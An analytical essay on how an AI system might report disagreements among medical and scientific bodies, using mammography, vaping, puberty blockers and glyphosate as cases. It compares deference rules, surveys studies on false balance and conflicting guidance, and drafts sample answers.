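The case for siding with the majority goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If three bodies are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right about 78% of the time, and adding more such bodies raises the figure. If two of the three copy the other, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

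Goldman makes the same point with probabilities. An endorsement is good evidence to the extent that a body is more likely to endorse a claim if it is true than if it is false. For two bodies, A and B, the strength of their joint endorsement is:

(chance A endorses it if true ÷ chance A endorses it if false) × (chance B then agrees if true ÷ chance B then agrees if false)

If B is just as likely to follow A into error as into truth, the second ratio is 1 and B's agreement adds nothing. This holds even if B follows A only 40% of the time. In this invented example, a reader starts out undecided, and A endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones:

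| Second body | Strength of the joint endorsement | Reader's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 80% |
| Agrees with A 90% of the time, whether A is right or wrong | 4 × 1 = 4 | 80% |
| Checks A's work: agrees 90% of the time if A is right, 60% if A is wrong | 4 × 1.5 = 6 | 86% |
| As accurate as A and fully independent | 4 × 4 = 16 | 94% |

*Clinical guidelines for children and adolescents experiencing gender dysphoria or incongruence* (Taylor, Hall and colleagues, 2024), part of the University of York's work for the Cass Review, traced the borrowing among 23 guidelines on gender treatment for minors. WPATH's 2012 standards strongly influenced four other guidelines, one from Australia, one from New Zealand and two from the United States, and formed the basis for the first draft of the Australian one. WPATH's 2022 standards then cited all four in support of their recommendations. A simple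 count favours treatment by a wide margin, since only Sweden and Finland had departed from the other guidance by 2022, but much of that margin comes from documents that repeat one another.

A body can rely on another's evidence review and still reach its own judgment. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Breast Cancer (Update)* describes its review of screening schedules as a summary of the American draft review with minor adaptations. Agreement between the two reviews on those findings therefore provides little more evidence than one review would. But the Canadian task force gave different advice, so it clearly weighed the benefits and harms for itself.

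Counting recommendations doesn't settle the question for the woman of 43. In a statement carried by The ASCO Post, radiologists objected that the American College of Physicians (ACP) contradicts nearly every other national society, "especially those with cancer expertise". Of six American bodies, however, only three recommend mammograms for all women of her age at average risk: the US task force, the radiologists and, since October 2024, the obstetricians' college. The American Cancer Society recommends screening from 45, so if she were 46, a majority would recommend it.

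Goldman accepts that numbers matter when nearly all the experts agree and are somewhat independent of one another. Where opinion is more evenly divided, he thinks a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that people should treat experts as independent until they have a reason not to. Goldman replied that experts in one field commonly learn from the same few people. An AI system comparing guidelines often doesn't have to assume independence or dependence, since it can check the reference lists.

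### The most recent verdict

A later panel can read everything an earlier one read, plus whatever has appeared since. This is a strong argument for preferring the newer verdict where research moves quickly, as it has on vapes and quitting smoking. The ACP already applies a version of this rule. Carolyn Crandall, who chairs its guidelines committee, told Healio that the college treats any guideline more than five years old as expired, which excluded the American Cancer Society's 2015 advice.

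But a new document may contain little new evidence. The ACP's April 2026 statement, the newest of the main American statements on mammograms, leaves the decision to a woman of 43 and her doctor, but it draws on older guidelines. New versions can also differ because the method has changed. According to MDedge, the Canadian panel's 2024 review included observational studies that its 2018 update had left out.

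An AI system that reports the newest position would tell the smoker to use other methods, because WHO's position dates from November 2025 and the last English evidence review from 2022. But the newest systematic review, Cochrane's of August 2026, found that vapes help more people quit than patches do, so the latest advice conflicts with the latest evidence.

The newest document on puberty blockers is the Australian draft of November 2026, which conditionally recommends them. Among finished documents, one candidate is the guideline for Germany, Austria and Switzerland, which treats blockers as an option after individual assessment. AWMF (2025), the association of German medical societies, lists it with a date of 24 June 2025. The US health department published its opposing report in May 2025 and the peer reviews in November, so which of the two is newer depends on the date used for the US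 report. A rule of reporting the newest verdict would also favour any organisation that reissued its old advice often enough.

### The best method

Researchers usually compare guidelines with AGREE II, a checklist of 23 items in six domains. These cover a guideline's aims, the people who had a say in it, the rigour of its methods, how clear its advice is, how easily doctors can put it into practice, and its editorial independence. The eight items on rigour cover such things as how the panel searched for evidence, how it linked the evidence to its advice and whether outsiders reviewed the draft. Two or more appraisers rate each item from 1 to 7, and each domain gets a percentage:

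domain score = (points given − fewest possible) ÷ (most possible − fewest possible) × 100

With three appraisers, the eight rigour items can total between 24 and 168 points. If every rating is a 4, the total is 96 and the score is 50%.

The rule has real appeal, because a developer can apply it without any opinion about mammograms or gender, and because a panel that searches properly is less likely to miss things. Taylor and colleagues scored these guidelines, among others:

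| Guideline | Rigour | Editorial independence | Blockers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2022 | 71% | 36% | Research or exceptional cases |
| Finland, 2020 | 51% | 0% | Case by case, at two research clinics |
| Endocrine Society, 2017 | 42% | 92% | Suggested for those who meet its criteria |
| WPATH, 2022 | 35% | 39% | Available to those who meet its criteria |
| AAP, 2018 | 12% | 69% | Supports access |

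Sweden's guideline clearly scores highest for rigour, and under it the 13-year-old would probably not get blockers outside research. The gap between Finland and the Endocrine Society is much smaller, about half a point per rating on the seven-point scale. NHS England paid for this appraisal to inform the Cass Review but had no role in the appraisal's conclusions. The appraisers did not score the Cass Review or the German and Australian documents, which came later.

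The most relevant ranking for mammograms is also out of date. *Clinical practice guidelines and consensus for the screening of breast cancer*, by Maes-Carballo, Mignini and colleagues, scored 40 documents from 2017 to 2020. Guidelines from Malaysia, the ACP, the Canadian task force and Colombia scored highest, and more than half of the 40 scored below 50%. Two of the top four came from cautious bodies, but the US task force wasn't included because its 2016 statement was too old and its next one hadn't appeared.

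Maes-Carballo and colleagues produced that ranking by averaging the six domains. In the questions and answers of its *AGREE II Instrument*, the AGREE Trust, the organisation behind the checklist, advises against combining the domains into one score. It also sets no cut-off for a good guideline and expects the importance of each domain to vary with the user's needs. A developer who wants a single winner therefore has to decide how much weight to give each domain.

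A good process doesn't guarantee good advice. Florez and colleagues scored the same 161 guidelines with AGREE II and with a draft of AGREE-REX, a newer tool that rates the recommendations themselves, and found only weak correlations between the two. The guidelines did worst on practical matters and on values, such as how well the panel had considered what patients and policymakers care about. Many of the bodies also disagree about values, so the AGREE II score, which rates method, is least informative about the part of the verdict they dispute.

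When the ACP selected guidelines by quality, the US task force's guideline and the Canadian draft both passed, so the rule did not narrow the choice to one. For the smoker, the rule would probably favour England's NICE, which considers vapes among the more effective options, over WHO, because WHO's statements describe no search for studies. The AGREE Trust says that documents that skip the standard steps tend to score poorly, especially on rigour.

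### The most independent body

A novice who can't judge the science can often find out who paid for it. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If only one of two experts has a reason to distort the truth, he thinks a novice with nothing else to go on is justified in trusting the other more.

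The table above shows how badly this rule can conflict with the previous one. The Endocrine Society ranks first on editorial independence and Finland last, so the 13-year-old would hear that doctors suggest blockers. But the score mostly reflects disclosure. It covers whether a document addresses its funder's influence and its authors' competing interests, and appraisers can give a 1 where a document has no information on an item. Finland's zero means all three appraisers gave both items the lowest rating, which is not evidence that anyone paid to influence the guideline.

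For mammograms, the rule excludes the radiologists, who earn money from them. An AI system can't use it to choose between the US task force's 2024 panel, whose candidates had to sell investments that created a conflict, and the ACP, which according to Swift paid for its guidance from its own budget and reported no relevant conflicts. The rule also doesn't help the smoker, because neither WHO nor the NHS sells nicotine.

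Financial interests are also not the only source of bias. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole discipline shares, because a novice can hardly detect it and the experts' agreement looks like confirmation. Disclosure forms miss some pressures, such as those on doctors who run gender clinics, agencies that have fought tobacco companies for decades, and panels that ministers can dismiss. A developer would have to decide whether independence from industry, from government or from the profession matters most.

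### Only what every body accepts

Under the last rule, the system reports a claim only if all the bodies accept it. Nobody could accuse it of taking sides, and the claims it reports are unusually trustworthy. When opposing bodies accept the same finding, at least one of them usually had a reason to dispute it, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among allies. For example, the Endocrine Society rated the evidence for puberty blockers as low even though it suggests using them.

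The 43-year-old woman would learn that she can have a mammogram if she understands the harms and wants one. The smoker would learn that vapour contains fewer toxic substances than smoke and that non-smokers shouldn't start. The 13-year-old would learn that blockers suppress puberty and that the evidence about their other effects is weak. These facts are useful, but only the woman would have an answer to her question.

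The rule of reporting only unanimous advice also gives each body a veto. When the remade American vaccine committee voted in December 2025 to end the universal birth dose of hepatitis B vaccine, a system following this rule would have had to stop recommending the dose, even though the evidence had not changed.

### Six rules and three people

| Rule | Woman of 43: mammogram? | Smoker of 45: switch to vapes? | 13-year-old: puberty blockers? |
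|---|---|---|---|
| National body | US: every two years. Canada: a draft against routine screening | England: yes | England: only in research. US: no single body |
| Majority | No clear majority | Depends on which bodies count | Yes, if eligible |
| Most recent | Her decision, with her doctor | WHO: use other methods | Australian draft: doctors can consider them |
| Best method | Probably her decision, from old scores | Probably yes | Sweden: research or exceptional cases |
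| Most independent | Rules out only the radiologists | No clear winner | Endocrine Society: yes, if eligible |
| Accepted by all | She can have one if she wants | No advice on switching | No advice |

Given the results in the last column, a developer who wanted the system to favour blockers could adopt the majority rule, and one who wanted it to oppose them could adopt the method rule. Both could truthfully say that the system only defers to experts. Developers could reduce this danger by choosing a rule before looking at its results and keeping it for every topic, but a rule that suits one topic may be absurd on another.

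### Splitting the difference

A system could also avoid choosing between the bodies by reporting a verdict halfway between theirs. Since the 2000s, philosophers have debated the related question of how far someone should move towards the opinion of an equally competent person who disagrees. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. He thinks each should become much less confident and treat the other's answer as about as likely as their own. Adam Elga similarly argues that a person should give an equal's opinion the same weight as her own. Thomas Kelly objects that this leaves out the evidence. If one of the two reasoned well and the other badly, he thinks the first has less reason to move.

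Elga and Christensen's approach of splitting the difference suits numerical estimates. For women in their forties, the Canadian reviewers put the relative risk of dying from breast cancer with screening at 0.85, and the American reviewers put it at 0.92. The midpoint is 0.885, which at the Canadian baseline risk means about 0.21 deaths prevented per 1,000 women over ten years. Reporting the range is still more honest than reporting the midpoint, because the reviewers used many of the same trials and differed over method.

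Recommendations don't average so well. The midpoint between a mammogram every two years and no mammograms might be one every four years, which none of these bodies recommends. Elga also notes that people rarely regard their opponents as equals on complicated moral and political questions, because they disagree about so many related matters. That describes the dispute over blockers fairly well. Kelly's approach would let the system side with whichever body reasoned better, but the system would have to study the evidence itself to find out which one did.

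### Letting the model read the studies

The most serious objection to deference is that a capable AI model may be able to judge the evidence itself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two ways to decide whom to believe when experts conflict: assess the issue or assess the experts. It calls the first "extremely unpromising" for a layperson, because experts have the advantage of training. A capable AI model isn't a layperson in this sense, because it may know the methods as well as a panel member. It can also read every trial and notice new ones within days, while panels take years. If it can tell that a panel has made a mistake, passing the mistake on seems perverse.

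The usual reply is that panels are more accountable than AI companies. Patients who disagree with a panel can complain to someone, and a government or a court can make the panel explain itself. An AI company can publish its method, as panels do, but its customers did not choose it to set screening policy, and it may change the model next month.

Another reply is that a model which forms its own verdicts can be manipulated in more ways. A company could flood the journals with favourable papers, much as Monsanto helped to write an influential review of Roundup. Users could argue the model into a different answer, and an owner or a government could adjust its training so that it gave certain studies more weight. Deference doesn't remove this risk, as the replacement of the American vaccine committee shows. But newspapers reported the members' dismissal within days and doctors challenged it in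 court, while a small change in how a model weighs evidence might go unnoticed.

These replies justify keeping the model from quietly replacing the panels' verdicts with its own, but they don't justify forbidding it to read the studies. A system that read only the recommendations could not tell that the Canadian and American panels disagree more about false alarms than about the trials. The sensible compromise is to let the model read the studies to explain and check the verdicts, and to have it label any conclusions as its own.

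### A rule for each layer

All six rules treat a verdict as one thing, although it has up to three layers. A better rule would handle each layer differently:

1. Report findings that the bodies share as facts.
2. Report the certainty of those findings, with the full range of ratings where the bodies differ.
3. Attribute each recommendation to the body that made it, and name the one that governs the user's care.

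| | Shared findings | Certainty | Advice, with the governing body first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 43 in the US | In trials, fewer than 1 death prevented per 1,000 women over ten years; many false alarms | Low for the trial estimate (Canada); moderate for the overall benefit (US) | US task force: every two years. ACP: her decision |
| Smoker of 45 in England | Less exposure to toxic substances than from smoking; more people quit than with patches | High for quitting; long-term harm unknown | NHS: vapes are among the most effective ways to quit. WHO: use other methods |
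| 13-year-old in England | Blockers suppress puberty; their effect on distress is unknown | Low to very low | NHS: only in research. Endocrine Society: suggested if eligible |

This keeps the strengths of the simpler rules. The system reports the same facts everywhere, as it should, and the advice it reports varies by place, as recommendations do in practice. It presents competing recommendations side by side, so it doesn't have to choose between them. If a government remakes a panel, the third layer changes but the first does not. In January 2026, the system would have told an American parent asking about the hepatitis B vaccine that the federal schedule had dropped the universal birth dose, that the AAP still recommended it, and that about 90% of infected newborns stay infected for life.

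The rule still requires the developer to judge which bodies can contribute to the first layer. Otherwise, any organisation could make a settled fact look disputed by denying it. The ACP's requirement of a published systematic review is a good test to borrow. It would exclude WHO's policy statements on vaping and the AAP's 2018 statement on gender care from the findings, but the system could still report what both organisations advise. Setting this test is less controversial than choosing between the bodies' verdicts, and the developer can publish it in advance and apply it to every topic.

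In the second layer, the American and Canadian ratings measure different things. A system that reported certainty as "low to moderate" would confuse them, so it has to state what each rating measures.

The governing body is sometimes hard to identify. For a woman in Manitoba it will soon be the province, which is lowering its starting age regardless of what the national draft advises. For an American teenager it may be a state legislature, which isn't a grading body. The system needs to know where the user lives, and it should make clear that a body "governs" by deciding what care is available or paid for, which doesn't make it more likely to be right.

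Glyphosate is the hardest case for this rule because the bodies disagree about the finding itself. The system could tell a groundskeeper who has sprayed Roundup for 20 years that neither IARC nor EFSA considers the human studies proof that it causes lymphoma. It would have to attribute the findings as well on whether glyphosate can cause cancer at all, giving him IARC's "probably" and EFSA's "unlikely" with the reasons for each. If he asked which was right, the system could stop deferring and offer its own reading of the rodent studies.

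## Whether naming the disagreement is enough

A developer could skip most of the work of separating findings from recommendations by having the system give a bare split, an answer that reports only that the bodies disagree. If a woman asked about mammograms, the system would name two or three bodies, give each one's advice in a sentence and stop.

Naming the disagreement has advantages. The statement is true, and anyone can check it against public documents. It lets the developer avoid taking a side, ranking the bodies or defending a reading of the trials. It also leaves the choice to the person who will live with the result, as some of the bodies want. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care, for example, began its draft advice by calling breast screening "a personal choice".

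People on opposite sides of an argument also tend to approve of answers that present both sides. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 political issues, such as abortion and gun control. Some answers argued for one side. Others gave each side a short paragraph and ended by saying that reasonable people disagree. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated answers that argued for their own side about 0.75 and those that argued for the other side below 0.5. The balanced answers averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side.

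This result is weaker evidence than it seems for only naming the disagreement. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose issues that turn on values, so their findings apply better to how many false alarms are acceptable than to whether glyphosate causes cancer. Their balanced answers also gave each side's arguments, which an answer that only names the disagreement leaves out. And a reader can approve of an even-handed answer and still misunderstand the evidence.

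### What the bare split leaves out

An AI system could truthfully say "the authorities disagree" about aspartame, mammograms and glyphosate, but it would be giving people the same information in three cases that call for different responses. Someone who drinks diet cola can stop worrying, because the aspartame verdicts are compatible. A woman of 43 deciding whether to have a mammogram should think about how much she minds false alarms. A groundskeeper who sprays glyphosate might wear gloves while he waits for better evidence.

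Users are free to ask why the bodies disagree, but they will ask only if they suspect the reason matters. Defenders of a deferring system might object that explaining the disagreement requires the kind of interpretation the system was meant to avoid, but it requires less than they might think, because many bodies publish the question they asked, their thresholds and the values behind their advice. The system can report these and attribute them.

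Reporting only that the bodies disagree also makes unequal processes look equal. In January 2026, such a report would have presented the federal vaccine schedule and the paediatricians' schedule as two expert opinions, although the CDC had changed six recommendations without consulting its own committee. A developer who starts judging processes risks choosing among bodies again, with all the problems of the rules for doing so, which is a good reason not to declare a winner. The system can still report plain facts about how a body reached its verdict, as long as it checks the same things for every body, such as whether each published a systematic review.

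The most practical complaint about reporting only the disagreement is that it leaves a person who has to decide no better off. In *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment on shopping, 89.3% of answers indicated that people had enough information when an AI summary and user reviews agreed, and 80.6% when the two conflicted. Most people still felt able to choose, though choosing headphones matters less than deciding about a cancer test. Feeling unsure is the correct response when experts are divided, but the bodies have also published estimates of benefit and harm that would help a woman decide, and a report of the disagreement alone leaves them out. The Canadian panel wanted screening programmes to use the number of women able to make an informed decision as a measure of quality, and an AI system that reported only the disagreement would do badly on that measure.

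Sometimes the user has no choice to make. A parent in England who hears that experts disagree about puberty blockers could spend weeks weighing the two sides before learning that the NHS doesn't currently provide them.

### False balance

The best-known objection is that reporting only the split can create false balance. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested this with the opinions of leading American economists. Each of 393 people saw one statement about the economy and the percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some also saw one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed.

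On a statement about carbon taxes, 93% of the economists agreed and 2% disagreed. On topics like this, people who saw the two comments perceived less agreement among the experts than people who saw only the percentages, even though the comments were on the same screen as the percentages. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. On a statement about the minimum wage, 38% agreed and 36% disagreed. The comments made little difference on divided topics like this.

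False balance is a smaller danger where experts really are divided, as they are over what to recommend about mammograms at age 43. The danger there is that readers will also doubt related claims that nobody seriously disputes. A smoker who hears that English health officials and WHO "disagree about vaping" may start to doubt that vapour contains fewer toxic substances than smoke, a claim both could accept.

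Koehler also found that people who read a favourable and an unfavourable comment on each of a series of films came to think that critics agreed less in general. A chatbot that reported a split at every opportunity might likewise lead its users to underestimate the agreement among medical bodies, which agree about a great deal.

Imundo and Rapp (2021) ran three experiments in which people read claims that contradict the scientific consensus on climate change. The claims lowered people's estimates of how much experts agree, even when the consensus view appeared beside them. The drop disappeared among people who then read a statement of where most experts and evidence stand. In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022), Rapp also describes a tendency to settle on whichever side is more comforting.

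Adding more voices to the better-supported side seems to help less. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people a mock television debate about a vaccine for an invented disease. The vaccine's opponent did about as much damage when five scientific advocates faced one opponent as when three faced three. A short warning about false balance before the debate reduced the damage, at least among the university students who took part. By analogy, an AI system probably has to tell the user which side the evidence supports, because listing more bodies on that side is unlikely to correct a false impression.

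That remedy works only when there is a consensus to report. Nobody can truthfully tell a woman of 43 that nearly all experts favour one course. On puberty blockers, a system can say that the reviewers who graded the evidence mostly rated its certainty low or very low, but this consensus is about the studies and doesn't settle what a family should do.

Current models may be less prone to false balance than critics fear. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that models did not retreat from the scientific consensus when a user expressed doubt. However, some held firm only by accident, and their firmness did not carry over to other subjects or to later turns in the conversation.

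### Two messages about vaping

One experiment comes close to testing what happens when people are told only that two bodies disagree, on a dispute covered in this report. Svenson, Freeman and Maynard (2022), in *The Effect of Conflicting Public Health Guidance*, recruited 334 people in the UK who smoked every day but didn't vape, and 368 who vaped every day. Each person read short statements from two unnamed public health organisations. The reassuring statement came from Public Health England's advice and the alarming one from a WHO tweet.

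Participants then rated five claims, such as "E-cigarettes are harmful" and "E-cigarettes are less harmful than combustible cigarettes". The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means the person considers vaping more harmful.

| What the two organisations reported | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| Both: not risk free, but a fraction of the risk of cigarettes | 36.7 |
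| One reassuring, one alarming | 41.9 |
| The same conflict, after a statement that smoking kills two in three lifetime users | 43.6 |
| Both: clear health risks and by no means safe | 49.4 |

The conflicting messages raised the score by about 5 points compared with two reassuring ones, a small effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. Two alarming messages raised it by about 0.6 standard deviations, so readers of the conflicting messages ended up a little less than halfway between the other two groups. Smokers and vapers reacted similarly, but smokers scored about 21 points higher on average, so what people already believed mattered far more than what they read in the experiment.

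The researchers also asked what the health organisations thought. Of the 352 people who had read one message of each kind, 206 did not say that the organisations were in conflict, and 160 of those said the organisations considered vapes less harmful than cigarettes. Svenson and colleagues treat this as a failed check, caused partly by people's existing attitudes. But the two statements are compatible, so some of the 206 may have understood the messages better than the check indicated.

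Under either explanation, more than half of the people who read the conflicting messages did not report a conflict. Telling them how deadly smoking is did not help, perhaps because smokers already knew. Nobody told them that only one of the messages compared vaping with smoking, and a natural next step would be to test whether saying so helps.

Svenson and colleagues recommend that health bodies agree on a message of harm reduction. An AI system can't make the bodies agree, and if it hid WHO's warning from smokers to keep them calm, it would be taking a side without telling them. The experiment measured beliefs within minutes of reading, so it doesn't show whether any smoker put off switching.

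### Confusion and trust

Many patients have come across conflicting advice before they ask a chatbot. According to the review *Conflicting health information*, studies suggest that roughly 50% to 75% of patients perceive conflicts in cancer screening guidelines. Telling these patients only that the guidelines disagree may add nothing to what they know.

Vijaykumar, McNeill and Simpson (2021), in *Associations between conflicting nutrition information, nutrition confusion and backlash*, surveyed 676 adults in the UK. People who had seen more conflicting advice on television and in online news were more confused about nutrition. Those who had heard it from health professionals showed more backlash, or negative feelings about nutrition advice. A survey taken at one time can't show which came first, and people already irritated by nutrition advice may be quicker to notice contradictions.

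Experiments give better evidence of cause. *Conflictive Uncertainty* (Zhu, Shou and colleagues, 2025) separated disagreement from ordinary vagueness. In one version of a scenario, two bloggers both estimated that a new medicine helps 30% to 70% of patients. In the second version, one blogger estimated 30% and the other 70%. The range was the same, but people who read the conflicting estimates found the bloggers less credible and had a weaker preference for the medicine.

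In the last of their three experiments, some participants learned only after a first round of questions that both conflicting sources were doctors. In that first round, the sources' credibility, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 54 when their estimates were vague and 39 when they conflicted. After participants learned the sources' profession, the score for conflicting estimates rose to 55, and most of the lost preference returned. Learning the profession at the same time as the conflict helped less.

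Grading bodies already have credentials, so an AI system can't repeat this remedy exactly. It could explain why two competent panels reached different verdicts, which might protect the panels' credibility in a similar way, though Zhu and colleagues did not test that. Their results also support giving a single range when reviewers have estimated the same quantity, instead of contrasting one body's number with another's.

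None of this is a reason for a system to hide the conflict. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, people read an announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine that was either confident or open about uncertainty, and then read conflicting information. Willingness to be vaccinated fell further among those who had read the confident version. The final difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance, but the confident announcement hadn't made people more willing at the start either. A chatbot that presents one body's verdict as settled takes a similar risk, because the user may later see the other verdict in the news.

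Fuller information also seems to do little harm to trust. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* describes an experiment with 2,928 unvaccinated UK adults. One group read a text that simply called COVID-19 vaccines safe and effective. Another read a longer text that called vaccination a personal choice and covered how well the vaccines worked, how often side effects occurred and what remained uncertain. The longer text did not undermine trust. In *Meta-summaries effective for improving awareness and understanding of COVID-19 vaccine safety research*, unvaccinated people who read summaries of the safety studies were more likely than those who read a CDC page to find that scientists agreed more than they had thought. Both experiments concerned a vaccine that the authorities supported, so although they show that people can cope with numbers and caveats,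 they don't show how people cope when the authorities disagree.

### From articles to conversations

No published trial seems to have tested AI answers that report a disagreement between medical bodies. The closest evidence, apart from the ratings of political answers, is a small experiment in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026). Participants trusted a balanced chatbot more than one that opposed their views, and at least as much as one that agreed with them.

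Trials of persuasion conflict on whether a conversation has more effect than a text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), talking with a model changed the political opinions of British adults 41% to 52% more than reading a message written by the same model. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) found the two about equally persuasive.

Health trials have found no clear advantage for conversation. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 915 adults who had never had bowel cancer screening. They received either a chatbot conversation, a single AI message, a text by experts or no message about screening. Both AI formats raised intention to take a stool test by about 13 points out of 100, compared with 7.5 for the experts' text. The researchers detected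 no difference between the chatbot and the single AI message, but could not establish that they were equivalent. TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?* describes an HPV vaccine trial in which a chatbot did about as well as standard written material at first, but the written material had the more lasting effect at 45 days.

In all of these trials the AI argued for one side, so they show how far an AI can move people, not how people handle a disagreement. They are still relevant to how an answer is designed, because even one that looks neutral puts something first and emphasizes some points over others. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), an experiment with 2,004 people, found that summaries at the top of a results page shifted attitudes more than summaries in the middle. Koehler's participants were also more willing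 to base policy on the economists' views when the first comment they read came from an economist who agreed with the statement. An AI system should therefore have a fixed rule for which body it names first, such as starting with the body that governs the user's care.

A conversation also has advantages over an article. The user is asking about her own decision and can ask what a term means, and the system can ask about her. The Canadian panel roughly estimates from trials that screening women in their forties prevents 0.27 deaths per 1,000 women at average risk, 0.44 among those with a moderate family history and 0.53 among those with dense breasts. Her answers about her family history and breast density could therefore nearly double the benefit she should consider.

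Facts also seem to persuade people in these exchanges more than the AI's authority does. *Just the Facts* (2026) pooled three experiments in which people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI. Belief fell by nearly 11 points even among people with low trust in AI, apparently because the AI supplied counterevidence. People who believe a conspiracy theory differ from patients facing a real dispute, but the result is a reason to expect that users will use the numbers and explanations they are given.

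The effects in a conversation are therefore probably in the same direction as those in the experiments on articles. A user who is told only that the bodies disagree is likely to trust them less and to move towards a middle position. The size of these effects is unknown, and a good follow-up question could reverse them.

### Three answers for a woman of 43

Suppose that a woman of 43 in the United States, at average risk, asks a chatbot whether she should have a mammogram. The simplest answer gives one body's verdict:

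> Yes. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends a mammogram every two years from age 40.

A bare split might read:

Medical bodies disagree about whether women in their forties should have routine mammograms. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends one every two years from age 40. The American College of Physicians advises these women to decide with their doctor, and a Canadian panel suggested not screening them routinely.

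A fuller answer needs numbers, which can come from the panels' estimates described earlier. Multiplying them by ten gives results per 10,000 women and avoids fractions of a death. The lowest estimate of benefit comes from applying the American relative risk to the Canadian baseline, and the highest comes from the Canadian cohort studies.

> The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends a mammogram every two years from age 40, and private insurers have to cover it. The American College of Physicians leaves the choice to you and your doctor. Of 10,000 women your age, about 18 would die of breast cancer over the next ten years without screening. Regular mammograms might prevent between 1 and 9 of those deaths, and the trial results suggest the low end. About 3,700 women would have a false alarm, and about 550 of them would have a biopsy. Very roughly 20 women would be treated for a cancer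 that would never have harmed them. Both bodies rely on much the same trials, but the task force also used computer models, which show a larger benefit over a lifetime, and it judged the benefit worth the false alarms. The College thinks the harms may outweigh the benefit at your age. If you would accept a better than one in three chance of a false alarm for a small chance of avoiding death from breast cancer, it makes sense to book a mammogram. Otherwise, you can wait and reconsider later.

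The one-line answer is accurate about the task force, is easy to act on and matches her insurance coverage. It would serve many women well. But a woman who dreads biopsies would not learn that she had a reason to hesitate, and if she later read about the College's advice, she might wonder what else the chatbot had left out.

If the system told her only that the bodies disagree, she would learn that the choice is open, but nothing that would help her make it. The Canadian panel rated the certainty of its false-alarm estimates as moderate, and the bodies broadly agree that the benefit at her age is small in absolute terms. Without those facts, she might reasonably but wrongly conclude that nobody knows what mammograms do.

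The third answer gives her information to weigh. Because it is much longer and some users would stop reading after the first paragraph, it starts with the advice that governs her care. It isn't perfectly neutral either, because someone has to choose to count deaths over ten years instead of years of life over a lifetime. The system can at least state the period its figures cover and supply the other figures if she asks.

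Her answer to the closing question replaces a judgement the panels would otherwise make for her. For instance, the Canadian panel regarded 150 recalls or 15 biopsies per 1,000 women as an important harm, and screening women in their forties far exceeds both thresholds. If she doesn't mind being recalled, the recall threshold shouldn't decide the matter for her.

### A parent asking about puberty blockers

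Suppose a parent in England asks an AI system about puberty blockers because their 13-year-old wants them. The system could answer simply that the NHS offers them only in research. That fact affects the family most, but it doesn't explain why other countries do otherwise. The system could add that the Endocrine Society suggests blockers for adolescents who meet its criteria, without explaining why the two bodies disagree. The parent could then easily conclude that one side has shown the drugs work and the other has shown they don't.

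A fuller answer can't follow the mammogram model exactly, because the numbers are missing:

> In England the NHS offers blockers only in research, and the planned trial is on hold, so your child can't get them from the NHS now. Reviewers broadly agree that blockers stop puberty, that bone density may suffer during treatment, and that the evidence on distress is too weak to show whether they help, so nobody can give you reliable odds. The NHS wants better evidence before it offers them widely, while the Endocrine Society gives more weight to preventing permanent changes that a young person doesn't want. It would help to talk with your child and the clinic about what worries your child most about puberty and what support is available meanwhile.

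The sentence about odds matters because a user may otherwise take "weak evidence" to mean "it doesn't work", or "doctors suggest it" to mean "it works". If the family lived somewhere that allowed blockers, the system would close by asking which they would regret more, unwanted permanent changes from puberty or possible lasting effects from a drug with unproven benefits. The child's own answer should count for a great deal. Without reliable odds, the family's decision has to depend more on their values than the woman's does on hers, and a system that invented a percentage to make the choice feel easier would mislead them.

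### The least an answer must add

Removing parts of the fuller answers shows which ones are necessary. Without the numbers, the woman can't tell whether the benefit is worth a biopsy to her. Without the reason for the split, the parent may mistake a dispute about which error is worse for a dispute about whether the drug works. If the answer leaves out what remains to be decided, both of them have a set of facts and no idea what to do with it. An adequate answer therefore adds at least this to the bare split:

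1. What the bodies agree on, in absolute numbers where these exist and with a plain statement where they don't.
2. The main reason their verdicts differ.
3. The question that the user's own preferences must settle, and whether the choice is actually available.

If one side has much weaker support or skipped its normal process, the answer must include that too. An answer about the federal vaccine schedule of January 2026 would have needed this, though one about mammograms doesn't.

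When the bodies disagree about a fact, such as whether glyphosate causes cancer, a user's preferences can't settle it. But a groundskeeper's values do affect how much trouble he would take to avoid a possible risk, so the AI's answer to him should end by raising that question and listing the precautions he could take.

All of this can fit into a few sentences, and the system can give the full set of figures if the user asks. Some users need to know only that the bodies disagree, such as a student who wants to know whether American and Canadian advice differs, or a doctor who knows the trials and is checking whether a guideline has changed. The same is true when every verdict permits what the user has already decided to do, as with a woman of 43 who understands the harms and wants a mammogram. If the system can't find out why two bodies disagree, it should report the disagreement and say that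 it doesn't know the reason, because a plausible but invented reason would be worse than none.
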